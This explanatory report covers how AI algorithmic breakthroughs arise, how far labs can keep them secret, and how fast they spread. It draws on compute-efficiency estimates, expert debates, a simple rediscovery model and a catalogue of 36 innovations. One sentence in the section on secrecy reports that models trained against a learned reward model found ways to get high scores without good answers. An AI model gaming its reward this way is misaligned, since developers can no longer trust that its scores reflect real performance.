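# Where AI breakthroughs originate, how far they can be kept secret, and how fast they spread

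## What an algorithmic breakthrough is and how one spreads

Developers build modern AI systems from computing power (compute), data and algorithms. Compute comes mostly from specialised chips, and researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual additions and multiplications the chips carry out. Algorithms are the methods that turn compute and data into a working model. An algorithmic breakthrough is a new method that makes a new kind of capability possible, or that cuts the compute needed for an existing one by a large factor.

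Frontier laboratories are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train models at or near the highest current capability. Analysts disagree on whether the next breakthrough will come from one of these companies, a university or a small team, and on how long the finder could keep it secret. This matters to companies because a better method can achieve the same results with far fewer chips, and to governments because the method could reach a rival state.

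### Breakthroughs and routine improvement

AI methods improve all the time. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. Most of the individual changes behind such a trend are small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) swapped single components of a small language model for older versions and found that most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Better training data also contributes, and a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, suggests that it may account for most of the measured progress. A breakthrough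 stands out from these routine improvements by its size or by what it makes possible.

The move from recurrent neural networks to the Transformer is the usual example. Before 2017, the leading language systems were recurrent networks, including the long short-term memory network (LSTM). A recurrent network reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a running summary, called the hidden state. Each state depends on the one before it, so a computer cannot work on all of them at once. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the input, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Extra chips do little to speed up these sequential steps.

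Researchers already had a technique called attention, which lets a network draw directly on any word in a text, but they almost always used it with a recurrent network. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses attention without recurrence. It scores each position in the text against the other positions, turns the scores into weights, and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. During training it can process all positions at once instead of in sequence, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. The larger of the paper's models trained for three and a half days on eight chips and beat the best earlier English-to-German systems by more than two points on BLEU, a score for agreement with human translations.

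The more recent example is reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced the model o1 and reported that it solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 12%.

OpenAI described its training method only as large-scale reinforcement learning, which means training by trial and error. In the published variant, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks whether each answer is correct, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the procedure in detail. The model writes 16 answers to a question, a rule scores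 each one, and the credit for an answer is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, each correct answer gets a credit of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the answers with positive credit more likely. DeepSeek's first model of this type saw no human examples of reasoning at this stage.

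How much of this is a new capability is debatable. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) raises the possibility that the training mainly improves the choice among behaviours that the underlying model could already produce. If so, any laboratory with a comparable underlying model already has most of what it needs.

### Measuring a gain

The compute efficiency gain of a method is the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach the same capability. An algorithm that gets the same result with half the compute has a gain of two. Effective compute is this gain multiplied by the compute that a developer actually spends:

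effective compute = compute efficiency gain × actual training compute

Suppose two laboratories can each use 10²⁴ FLOP for a training run, and one finds a method with a gain of 5. Its run then has 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of effective compute. The other laboratory would need five times as many chips, or five times as long, to match it with the old method.

Vaswani and colleagues reported that Google's recurrent translation system took about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train and scored 24.6 BLEU on English-to-German translation. The smaller of their two Transformer models took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and scored 27.3. By compute alone, the gain in training efficiency is roughly sevenfold, and the true gain must be larger because the Transformer also translated better.

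Describing an algorithmic gain with a single number can be misleading, because some gains grow with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues therefore write the gain as a function f(C), where the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. For many improvements, f is roughly constant. If f rises with C, the innovation is scale-dependent. Extrapolating from experiments on small models, they classify the Transformer as scale-dependent. Because the gain from such a method grows with compute, the method is easy to underrate when tested on a small model, and if it leaks, it is worth most to whoever has the most chips.

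The measure works poorly for reasoning models. Ho and colleagues deliberately left out improvements made after the main training run, and Epoch AI acknowledges that no existing estimate fully captures these improvements. OpenAI also found that o1 scored higher when it used more compute on each answer, which is not included in a count of training FLOP. Nobody can say with much confidence how large a conventional model would need to be to match o1 on the AIME.

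### What a laboratory can keep secret

A laboratory with a new method can conceal several things separately, and each is useful to a rival for a different purpose.

| What can be secret | What a rival can do with it | What the rival still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| That the result exists | Decide that the search is worth money and staff | The idea and everything that follows from it |
| The core idea | Skip the search and start experiments | Data, settings, code, compute, skilled staff |
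| The detailed recipe (data, settings, failed attempts) | Avoid much of the trial and error | Code, compute, engineers |
| The code | Save engineering work | Compute, data, people who understand the code |
| The trained weights | Run and adapt the finished model at once | Chips to run it, and a method for building the next one |

A proof of possibility shows that a result is achievable without showing how to achieve it. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* examined GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in May 2020, and eight models resembling it. It judged, from these case studies, that publicity about GPT-3's capabilities did more than any other factor to speed up the development of such models. DeepMind and Google's own laboratories already had the engineers, data and chips but, according to the report, had not appreciated how useful such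 a model would be. OpenAI had also published a good deal about the method, so the effect of the news cannot be cleanly separated from the effect of the paper.

A core idea can be small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives the Transformer's attention mechanism as an example. A recipe contains more detail. *DeepSeek-R1* lists learning rates, batch sizes and the training step (8,200) at which DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length and saw accuracy jump. It also explains that DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network to score the reasoning, because in large training runs the model found ways to get high scores without good answers. A rival who knows only the core idea may have to learn that through its own experiments.

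Rethink Priorities estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that the compute for the whole project, including preliminary experiments and failed attempts, cost about $49 million. Both estimates are highly uncertain, but if they are right, about three quarters of the compute went to work other than the final run. A rival with a complete recipe would avoid some of that work.

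Weights are the numbers that training sets in a model, and they fit in a file. A thief who copies the file has a working system the same day. Stealing a method doesn't provide a system right away, but the thief can apply it to successive generations of models. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider certain methods more valuable than any single model, provided the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use them. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

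Some developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, though the data and code may stay private. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes openness in terms of which components a developer makes available for inspection and modification.

A rival without a model's weights or recipe can still learn from it through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the strict sense, the weaker model learns from the full set of probabilities that the stronger one assigns to possible next words, but people now also use the term for training on ordinary text output. Distillation can take very little compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a compressed copy of the language model BERT, which kept 97% of the original's capabilities for about 3% of its training compute. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security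 Doomer*, doubts that a company can defend against distillation without making its product less useful. OpenAI made this kind of trade with o1 when it showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, and it named competitive advantage among its reasons.

### Four dates in the life of an idea

A spillover is knowledge that one organisation pays for and another benefits from. Published papers and employees who change jobs both produce spillovers. Replication means reaching a result that another group has shown, with or without using its published method. Rethink Priorities applied a stricter test, requiring a replica to have the same architecture as the original and perform within 2% of it on the same benchmarks. Independent rediscovery means finding the same method without any information from the first finder. A team that starts work because it has read a rival's announcement does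 not meet this definition, even if it works out every detail itself.

Four dates help to keep these events apart:

- internal discovery, when the finder first knows that the method works;
- public announcement, when outsiders learn of the result;
- publication of the method, which may never happen;
- first replication, when another group reaches a comparable result.

The replication lag is the time from one group's public result to another group's comparable result. The dates need not fall in the order given. For the Transformer, the June 2017 paper was both the announcement and the publication. For o1, OpenAI announced the result but withheld the method, so other groups started work before any publication. *o1 a technical primer* relays the observation that a careful reader could reconstruct quite a lot from the wording of the announcement.

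Replications can also be kept secret. DeepMind had Gopher, a model better than GPT-3, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Rethink Priorities estimates that DeepMind then delayed the Gopher paper by about nine months, so an outsider comparing publication dates would have thought DeepMind much further behind than it was. Meta's OPT-175B, an explicit copy of GPT-3 whose weights researchers could request, arrived 23 months after the GPT-3 paper. The time GPT-3 took to spread can fairly be put at seven months, when a strong competitor had the capability, or at 23 months, when a much wider group did.

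Keeping a result secret lengthens the time between discovery and announcement. Rivals then have no proof that the result is possible, and they can get the method only through theft, leaks or independent rediscovery. The public gets no warning either. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* raises this concern about advanced systems that companies use internally and that policymakers and outside auditors cannot see. Keeping only the method secret lengthens the time between announcement and publication. It may also lengthen the replication lag, but how much depends on how far the announcement narrows the search for the method.

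The kind of secrecy a company can maintain depends partly on the breakthrough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues contrast the concept of a reasoning model, which outsiders notice easily, with a subtle training trick that leaves no visible trace. Selling a new kind of capability reveals that it exists. But if a company has only found a cheaper way to train, it can sell the resulting model without rivals knowing whether it had a better method or more chips.

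Rediscovery limits how long a developer can keep a breakthrough to itself. Rethink Priorities guesses that if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the earlier scaling research, someone else would have made one of the two discoveries in about six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

### If advanced AI waits on an insight

These distinctions matter most if much more capable AI depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Data centres take a long time to build and are hard to hide, so if capability rose only with compute, outsiders could watch it coming. An insight might give them very little notice. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. At that rate, a method with a gain of 100 would deliver at once what would otherwise take almost three years of growth, without any new data centres. Only the finder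 would know about it until it was announced. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay on security at AI companies, treats such methods as assets that a rival state could steal, on a par with the weights. Who could act on the idea would depend on who held it and how much compute it needed. A method that worked on modest hardware would let a small group do what only the largest companies can do now. A university team that found a scale-dependent method might be unable to use it fully, and would have to publish it, sell it, or take it to a company with enough chips.

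## The main views on who will find the next breakthrough and whether it can be kept secret

The largest laboratories have the most compute and the highest-paid researchers, but they also have strong reasons to keep improving the methods they already use, which leaves room for a small team to try something else. Whoever finds the next breakthrough may not be able to keep it secret even if they don't publish it, because employees leave and rivals work it out for themselves.

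### The case for the largest laboratories

Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that the companies with the most compute are the most likely to find new methods. A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can copy their methods or train on their models' outputs, but both mainly help it catch up. To overtake the leaders, it would have to invent better methods faster than they do, and Ho thinks the opposite is more likely.

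His main reason is that ideas need testing, which takes compute. A researcher has to find out whether a new training method works, and then whether it still works in larger models. AI companies already spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, so it could test more ideas and test them at larger scales. Innovations whose benefits depend on scale add to this advantage.

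Large laboratories can also spend more on researchers. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Even adjusted for China's lower cost of living, the American salaries are about twice as high. The American companies hire from rivals and universities, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay in the United States. However, Ho does not treat high pay as a guarantee of new ideas, because it is not yet clear what Meta's new laboratory will achieve after its expensive hiring campaign.

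A company with a frontier model also has a newer advantage, because it can run many copies of the model on its own research. In April 2026 Ho thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Large laboratories could then pull further ahead in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

Ho accepts that a shortage of compute can be useful because it pushes a company towards risky "moonshots" that would save a great deal if they worked, whereas a company planning an enormous training run loses far more if an untested method fails. DeepSeek, for example, developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for the text it has already processed. Ho also concedes that earlier breakthroughs may not have needed much compute to conceive, though he thinks it significant that companies rich in compute made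 many of the most notable ones. But these large companies also employ so many researchers that they might have made a good share of the discoveries even if compute had nothing to do with it.

### The case for a small team

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, disagrees with Ho about what remains to be discovered. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that language models will never found and run a large company without human help, however much their developers add to them. He expects a different kind of learning algorithm to do it. If he is right, experience with language models and the data centres to train them may help little in finding that algorithm.

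Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million repeating units with a similar structure, and he regards it as a single general-purpose learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a fairly small genome, and little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees. Yet humans went on to invent farming, science and computers without any change to that design. Byrnes infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet, and that one good idea could supply most of what is missing.

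He guesses, based on his understanding of how the brain computes, that a single gaming graphics chip could train such a system from scratch to human level. That would put the experiments within reach of almost any university group. He thinks progress depends on "researchers playing with toy models, and publishing stuff on arXiv and GitHub", which are sites for sharing papers and code. Their work could stay obscure for a long time, because a new approach attracts little money or attention until it does something language models cannot.

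After that point, Byrnes expects very fast progress. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out far better and faster than people in nearly every field, would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions of person-years for the same progress. In calendar time, he expects it to take two years at most.

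One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes admits that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields where people can make a lot of money, but he gives exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin, which people could have invented years earlier. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, though the proof might turn out to be short.

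Byrnes also looked for support in the history of language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that, leaving aside the Transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm have reduced the compute needed for training by less than a factor of ten since 2018. The estimate excludes better data, methods for handling long texts and adjustments to particular hardware. Byrnes takes this as a sign that researchers get close to the best version of a new approach quickly, without thousands of person-years of small refinements. If so, a small group would have less need of a large laboratory's accumulated experience. He calls this weak evidence, and says that he wrote the essay quickly and has never trained a language model.

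Readers who commented on *Foom & Doom 1* challenged several of these steps. One objected that Byrnes offers only intuition to support his prediction that a small, little-watched group will suddenly succeed. Another pointed out that several alternatives to the Transformer match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. A third replied that these alternatives may share a limit of the whole approach. A commenter who had built models of the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, suspected that the missing piece would add to a language model rather than replace it. This last objection is the strongest one to the case for a small team, because if it is right, the companies with the best language models would be best placed to find and test the missing piece.

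Another commenter gave a reason to take small groups seriously that doesn't depend on Byrnes's guess about the gaming chip. He estimated that a human brain performs very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime. That much compute cost about $200,000 when he wrote, and he expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. A well-funded university group could afford a few experiments of that size.

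Ilya Sutskever also expects new ideas to matter more than further scaling. He co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and did much to persuade the field that larger models would be better. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, when people tried many different things, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks another hundredfold increase in scale would improve AI without transforming it, and that the field is therefore returning to research, "just with big computers".

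He thinks large companies might miss the next idea because research is a riskier investment than scaling. More data and compute bring a fairly predictable improvement, while a research project may produce nothing. Companies therefore preferred scaling and all started doing the same thing, which led to a world with "more companies than ideas". He thinks they mainly lack an explanation of why people generalise so much better than models do. A teenager, for example, learns to drive in about ten hours, with no program checking every attempt.

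Sutskever separates the compute needed to show that an idea works from the compute needed to build the best system with it. In the 1990s, researchers had good ideas, but their computers were too small to demonstrate them convincingly. He thinks a modern research company has enough compute for a convincing demonstration, and that the largest data centres matter most when everyone uses the same method.

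Dwarkesh Patel, who was interviewing Ilya Sutskever, objected that researchers adopted the Transformer gradually, as they tested it with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how a small company with 50 ideas would know which one was the next Transformer. Sutskever answered that his rivals spend much of their money on serving customers, sales staff and product features, so the difference in research budgets is smaller than it looks. Patel replied that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than Sutskever's company had raised in total. Sutskever said that OpenAI divides this among many projects. His answer is convincing for a company that already has one or two ideas it believes in, but a company choosing among 50 would have to divide its budget too.

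Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that predicting text is the wrong basis for human-level AI. He favours systems that learn a model of how the world works from video and other sensory data, and use it to plan. His designs predict an abstract summary of what will happen next and ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. In 2024 he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on language models, because large companies had taken over that field and a student could add little.

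### Companies built on a new approach

Several researchers have raised money to act on such beliefs. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. According to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*, SSI raised $1 billion and then another $2 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion. On 27 July 2026, SSI announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia, which invested $5 billion and promised access to its Vera Rubin computing platform.

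SSI has published almost nothing about its work, and outsiders do not know what kind of system it is building or how it is training that system. A month after the Nvidia announcement, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close. Globes put the total SSI has raised at $7 billion, which does not quite match the sums Xataka reported.

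Nvidia's investment in SSI is weak evidence that SSI's method works. Xataka reasons that Nvidia would not have invested so much unless it was fairly sure the work was leading somewhere, but Nvidia also gains a large customer for its chips. The deal also makes SSI a poor example of a group with little compute. If SSI finds the next breakthrough, that would support Sutskever's belief that a focused company can beat larger ones, but it would be weak evidence about whether a university group could have done the same.

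LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop his kind of world model. Like SSI, it has far less money than OpenAI or Google but far more than a university department.

### Why secrets may not last

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that a closed approach is a temporary defence when the technology is changing so fast, and that OpenAI's secrecy could not stop others from catching up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting strength was its staff and what they had learned on the job. On this view, a company gives away little by publishing a method, because the people who can invent the next one still work there. Liang also thought openness made the company more attractive to researchers. He had good reason to favour openness, since DeepSeek was behind the leaders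 and had fewer secrets to lose.

Ho expects methods to spread through gossip, researchers who change employers, and careful reading of public information. He also expects rivals to attempt something once they see it is possible. He calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because many had thought running a mile in under four minutes was impossible until Roger Bannister did it in 1954. Ho stresses that knowledge travels in every direction, so leaks do not necessarily help the companies that are behind. A large laboratory can read DeepSeek's papers as easily as DeepSeek can study OpenAI's products.

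In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates the value of inside information. He compares a job at a frontier laboratory, with access to whatever an employee would normally learn, to a crystal ball that shows him everything he would know as an outsider some months from now. He guesses that the two would be equally useful if the crystal ball saw 2.5 months ahead, and the laboratory employees he asked gave similar answers.

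One reason is that he doubts AI companies have "that much secret sauce". Open-weight models are not very far behind closed ones, although their developers have less compute and worse data. If the closed labs had discovered powerful methods and kept them private, the gap should be wider. He also finds that companies track rumours about one another, and he often learns about one company from friends at another.

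We can't infer from his estimate how long a rival would take to copy a secret method. Shlegeris was asking what would help him make AI safer, and he says that most details of architecture and training matter little for that purpose, but they could be very useful to a competitor. He is also unusually well connected, so the gap between his knowledge and an employee's is smaller than it would be for most outsiders. He points out that developers of open-weight models have probably relied heavily on distillation, which makes their models look closer to the frontier than their methods are.

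Byrnes is even more doubtful that the kind of breakthrough he expects could be kept secret. He thinks that once people knew the method, tens of thousands of individuals and organisations around the world could train a superintelligence. A group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could proceed more carefully, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

### Why secrets may hold

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *Lock Down the Labs* in June 2024 as part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He observed that laboratories used to publish most of their advances, so everyone used the same basic methods. Because they had since stopped, he expected their methods to diverge. He also expected useful text to run short, so that progress would depend on new training methods that the leading American laboratories were then developing. He estimated that a lead in these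 methods could be worth as much as having ten or even a hundred times more compute.

Aschenbrenner thought the laboratories' security was so poor that China could take their most important methods within a year or two. He claimed that the laboratories could keep their secrets much better if they tried, and used trading firms as an example. An employee of a successful trading firm could give away its strategy in an hour's conversation, yet such firms keep their strategies private and continue to make money from them.

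The comparison with trading works better for some AI companies than for others. A trading firm can profit from a strategy without showing it to anyone. OpenAI has to sell access to its models, which exposes new capabilities and allows distillation. SSI sold no product in its first two years, so its position was closer to a trading firm's. Sutskever also keeps his ideas to himself. When Patel asked him how a machine might learn as efficiently as a person, he said he had many opinions on it but that "not all machine learning ideas are discussed freely".

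Despite his doubts about secret methods, Shlegeris gives several examples of successful secrecy. OpenAI had an early version of the method behind o1 by November 2023 and released the model ten months later. He has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its rivals also knew about the method. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew how to balance the size of a model against the amount of training data before DeepMind published the rule in its 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla. Keeping that rule from the public gave none of the three laboratories much of an advantage over the others.

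He expects secrecy to depend on how close the competition is. When no laboratory is far ahead, each has to release new models quickly, and outsiders soon learn what the models can do. A company whose AI had sped up its own research might become confident of its lead and keep its best models for internal use, and less gossip might get out. So Liang could be right about 2024 and Aschenbrenner about a later period in which one company is far ahead.

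Each side can cite events after June 2024. DeepSeek published R1 and much of its method in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1, which fits Liang's prediction. But o1 was easy for outsiders to notice, and Aschenbrenner's argument is stronger for hidden training tricks like the kind Brass-Gershovich and colleagues described.

### Four possible outcomes

Who finds a method and how well the finder protects it are separate matters, and any combination is possible.

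If a large laboratory makes the discovery and the method gets out, its main rivals can use it within months, and the competition again depends on who has the most chips and the best engineers. Ho's argument suggests roughly this outcome. If the laboratory keeps the method secret, it has both the largest data centres and the best way to use them. This is the lead Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories to protect.

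If a small team publishes its discovery or cannot protect it, others can use it. Those others could be tens of thousands of groups if Byrnes is right, or mainly the largest companies if the method needs a lot of compute.

The remaining possibility is that a small team makes the breakthrough and keeps it secret. Sutskever described something like this as SSI's original plan, which was to avoid the market and come out only when it was ready. He told Patel that he now sees more value in showing people powerful AI early. A team that followed the original plan could surprise governments as well as competitors.

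### A simple model of rediscovery

A small calculation shows how these arguments affect the length of a lead. It is only an illustration, and the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that N groups are looking for the same idea and that each finds it at a rate of r a year. A group's chance of success stays the same however long it has been looking. Together the groups have a rate of N × r, so the average wait for the first discovery is:

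first discovery = 1 / (N × r) years

The other N − 1 groups continue the search. On average, one of them succeeds after a further:

second discovery = 1 / ((N − 1) × r) years

With five groups and r = 0.1, the first discovery takes 2 years on average, and a second group finds the same idea an average of 2.5 years later. This lead varies widely, with about a one in three chance that it lasts less than a year and about a one in seven chance that it lasts more than five.

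Now suppose the first group announces its result and the news triples the others' rate of discovery, as the four-minute-mile effect might. The four rivals, each with a rate of 0.3 a year, have a combined rate of 1.2, and the average lead falls from 2.5 years to 10 months. The chance that a rival succeeds within the first year rises to 70%.

Leaks shorten the lead too. If the first group keeps quiet about its result but the method leaks at an average rate of once a year, the combined rate is 0.4 for rediscovery plus 1 for leaks, and the average lead is under nine months. If the group announces the result and the method still leaks at that rate, the average lead is about five and a half months. Good security is therefore worth much more to a company that also hides the existence of its result. Stopping all leaks would lengthen that company's lead from about nine months to two and a half years,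 but would add only four and a half months to the lead of a company that had announced its result.

The calculation leaves out shared background knowledge. Researchers at different laboratories read the same papers, use the same chips and run into the same problems, so they tend to have the same ideas at around the same time. For example, three laboratories had worked out the same data rule by 2022. When one group succeeds, others may already be close, so its real lead may be shorter than the calculated one.

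The groups are also unequal. Suppose that one large laboratory finds ideas at a rate of 0.3 a year and four small ones at 0.05 each. The first discovery still takes 2 years on average. The large laboratory is more likely to make it, and if it does, the small ones need another 5 years on average to repeat it. A small laboratory that gets there first can expect a lead of only about 2.2 years.

The formula also assumes that everyone is looking for the same thing. Under Byrnes's assumptions, hardly anyone at the large laboratories is working on the right problem. News of a success could raise their rate of discovery from almost nothing, which might shorten the lead far more than a tripling would. A group that has the idea must still build a working system, and Ho allows about three months for a new training run alone.

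### The main points of disagreement

Ho and Sutskever agree that the best system will usually need a great deal of compute, but they disagree about how large an experiment researchers need to recognise a good idea. If a method's advantage depends on scale, the experiment may have to be large. Byrnes instead assumes an idea whose advantage is so large that it shows on a single chip. On this question, the compute researchers used to first demonstrate past innovations is therefore better evidence than the size of the companies that later used them.

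People also disagree about how much it helps researchers to know that a breakthrough is possible. Byrnes and Sutskever both treat the human brain as proof that a machine could learn far more efficiently than today's models do. Researchers have had that proof since the field began and still have not found the method. News of a rival's success is more useful when it also indicates what kind of method to look for, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did.

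Aschenbrenner thinks strict security can stop most leaks. Shlegeris regularly hears gossip from inside the companies, which gives some reason to doubt that anyone has managed it so far. Liang's argument applies even without leaks. If competent rivals can work out a method for themselves within months, even perfect security will not protect it for long. To answer him, Aschenbrenner would have to show that important methods are both possible to guard and hard to rediscover.

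Ho, Aschenbrenner and Byrnes disagree about how much a better method is worth compared with more compute. Ho thinks better methods can rarely make up for having a tenth of a rival's compute, except perhaps for breakthroughs as large as reasoning models. Aschenbrenner expects the important secrets to be worth at least a tenfold increase in compute. If Byrnes is right about the gaming chip, a large data centre would let its owner run many more copies of the new system but would not stop others from building one.

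## Where past innovations came from and how much computing power they took

We can check whether discovery needs as much compute as Ho thinks, or as little as Byrnes and Sutskever think, by looking at past innovations. The papers that introduced them usually describe the models the researchers trained and the chips they used. Researchers at companies wrote most of these papers, but many of the experiments were small enough for a university to run.

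### A catalogue of 36 innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers used to develop the methods in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and he wanted to know whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting researchers' compute. He chose these two models because they were among the best open models at release and their developers had described the training in detail. He listed 36 methods that the developers had used, including those carried over from earlier versions. All 36 are for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

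For each method, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including models trained only for comparison. He also noted the speed of the hardware. The total for the Transformer paper is about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The table below gives six of his totals. The last column roughly converts each total into running time on a newer machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, assuming the machine runs at 40% of its top speed.

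| Innovation | Year | What it does | Sector | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Time on eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common fragments | Academic | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 47 minutes |
| Transformer | 2017 | Uses attention without recurrence | Industry | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Computes attention with less movement of data in memory | Academic | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2 days |
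| Chinchilla scaling rule | 2022 | Balances model size against training data | Industry | 1.05 × 10²³ | 1 year |
| Multi-head latent attention | 2024 | Reduces the memory needed for earlier text | Industry | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 years |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several words ahead | Industry | 3.9 × 10²³ | Nearly 4 years |

A university group with one such machine could repeat every experiment in the Transformer paper in an afternoon. In a month, the machine would supply about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is at least as much as 24 of the 36 papers used.

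However, some of the research in those 24 papers needed many chips at the same time. Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP, and eight of these nine make a calculation more efficient without changing its result. Researchers can therefore test such a method by running a few steps and measuring the speed, without training a whole model. But if the method divides a model among hundreds of chips, they need hundreds of chips to test it. One such method from 2021 used hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

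Barnett therefore considered limits on total compute and on hardware. If a government had capped each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, about half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible. A cap of eight H100 chips would also have left about half, though a different half. The hardware figure is less reliable because his table gives no hardware speed for 13 of the papers, and most of these used a lot of compute (more than 2 × 10²¹ FLOP for 12 of them).

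The compute used per innovation has also risen quickly, by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), excluding innovations that took almost no FLOP. Chips' performance per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so the price of a typical set of experiments nearly doubled annually. None of the eight innovations from 2024 would have fitted under the GPT-2 cap, and seven of them used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. Barnett calculates that if the trend continued to 2028, the median innovation of this kind would take 10²⁴ FLOP. That would take the machine with eight H100s about ten years.

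This looks like good evidence for Ho, but researchers do not always need all the compute they use. Groups with faster hardware ran larger experiments, as one would expect if people use what they have. A group with less compute might have reached the same conclusion by training smaller models and stopping unpromising runs early. But the published totals leave out failed attempts and early exploration, and often the later work that showed a method still helped in larger models, so the researchers used at least that much compute, even if they might have needed less.

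The choice of models also affects the results. Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may use methods that took far more compute to find, but outsiders cannot add them to the catalogue. The catalogue also excludes methods used after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models. Barnett notes that this later training has generally used less compute than pretraining, so its methods may have taken less compute to develop, although companies are now spending more on it.

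Data is another gap in the catalogue. Only four of the 36 innovations concern the choice or preparation of training text, while Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of the recent gains. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice tasks they use for reinforcement learning. If better data does account for most of the gains, rich companies have a larger advantage than the catalogue suggests.

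### Companies and universities

Of the 36 innovations, 29 came from industry and seven from universities. Six of the seven academic papers used less than 10²¹ FLOP, while 17 of the 29 industry papers used more. The seventh academic paper, a 2024 study of training data, used 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP. One of the other six, on a 2023 method for handling very long texts, still depended on unusual equipment, because its inventors tested the method on hardware equivalent to about 400 H100s.

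Some of the 29 industry papers came not from frontier laboratories but from companies that were fairly small or mainly in other businesses. Barnett records each paper's sector and country but not the employer. Rotary position embedding, a method for giving a Transformer each word's position in the text, came from a Chinese company other than DeepSeek and took about 10²⁰ FLOP. Both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 use it. Companies in Canada and Singapore each contributed a method for dividing training among many chips. These cases support the claim that a small team can find something useful, even though Barnett classifies them as industry.

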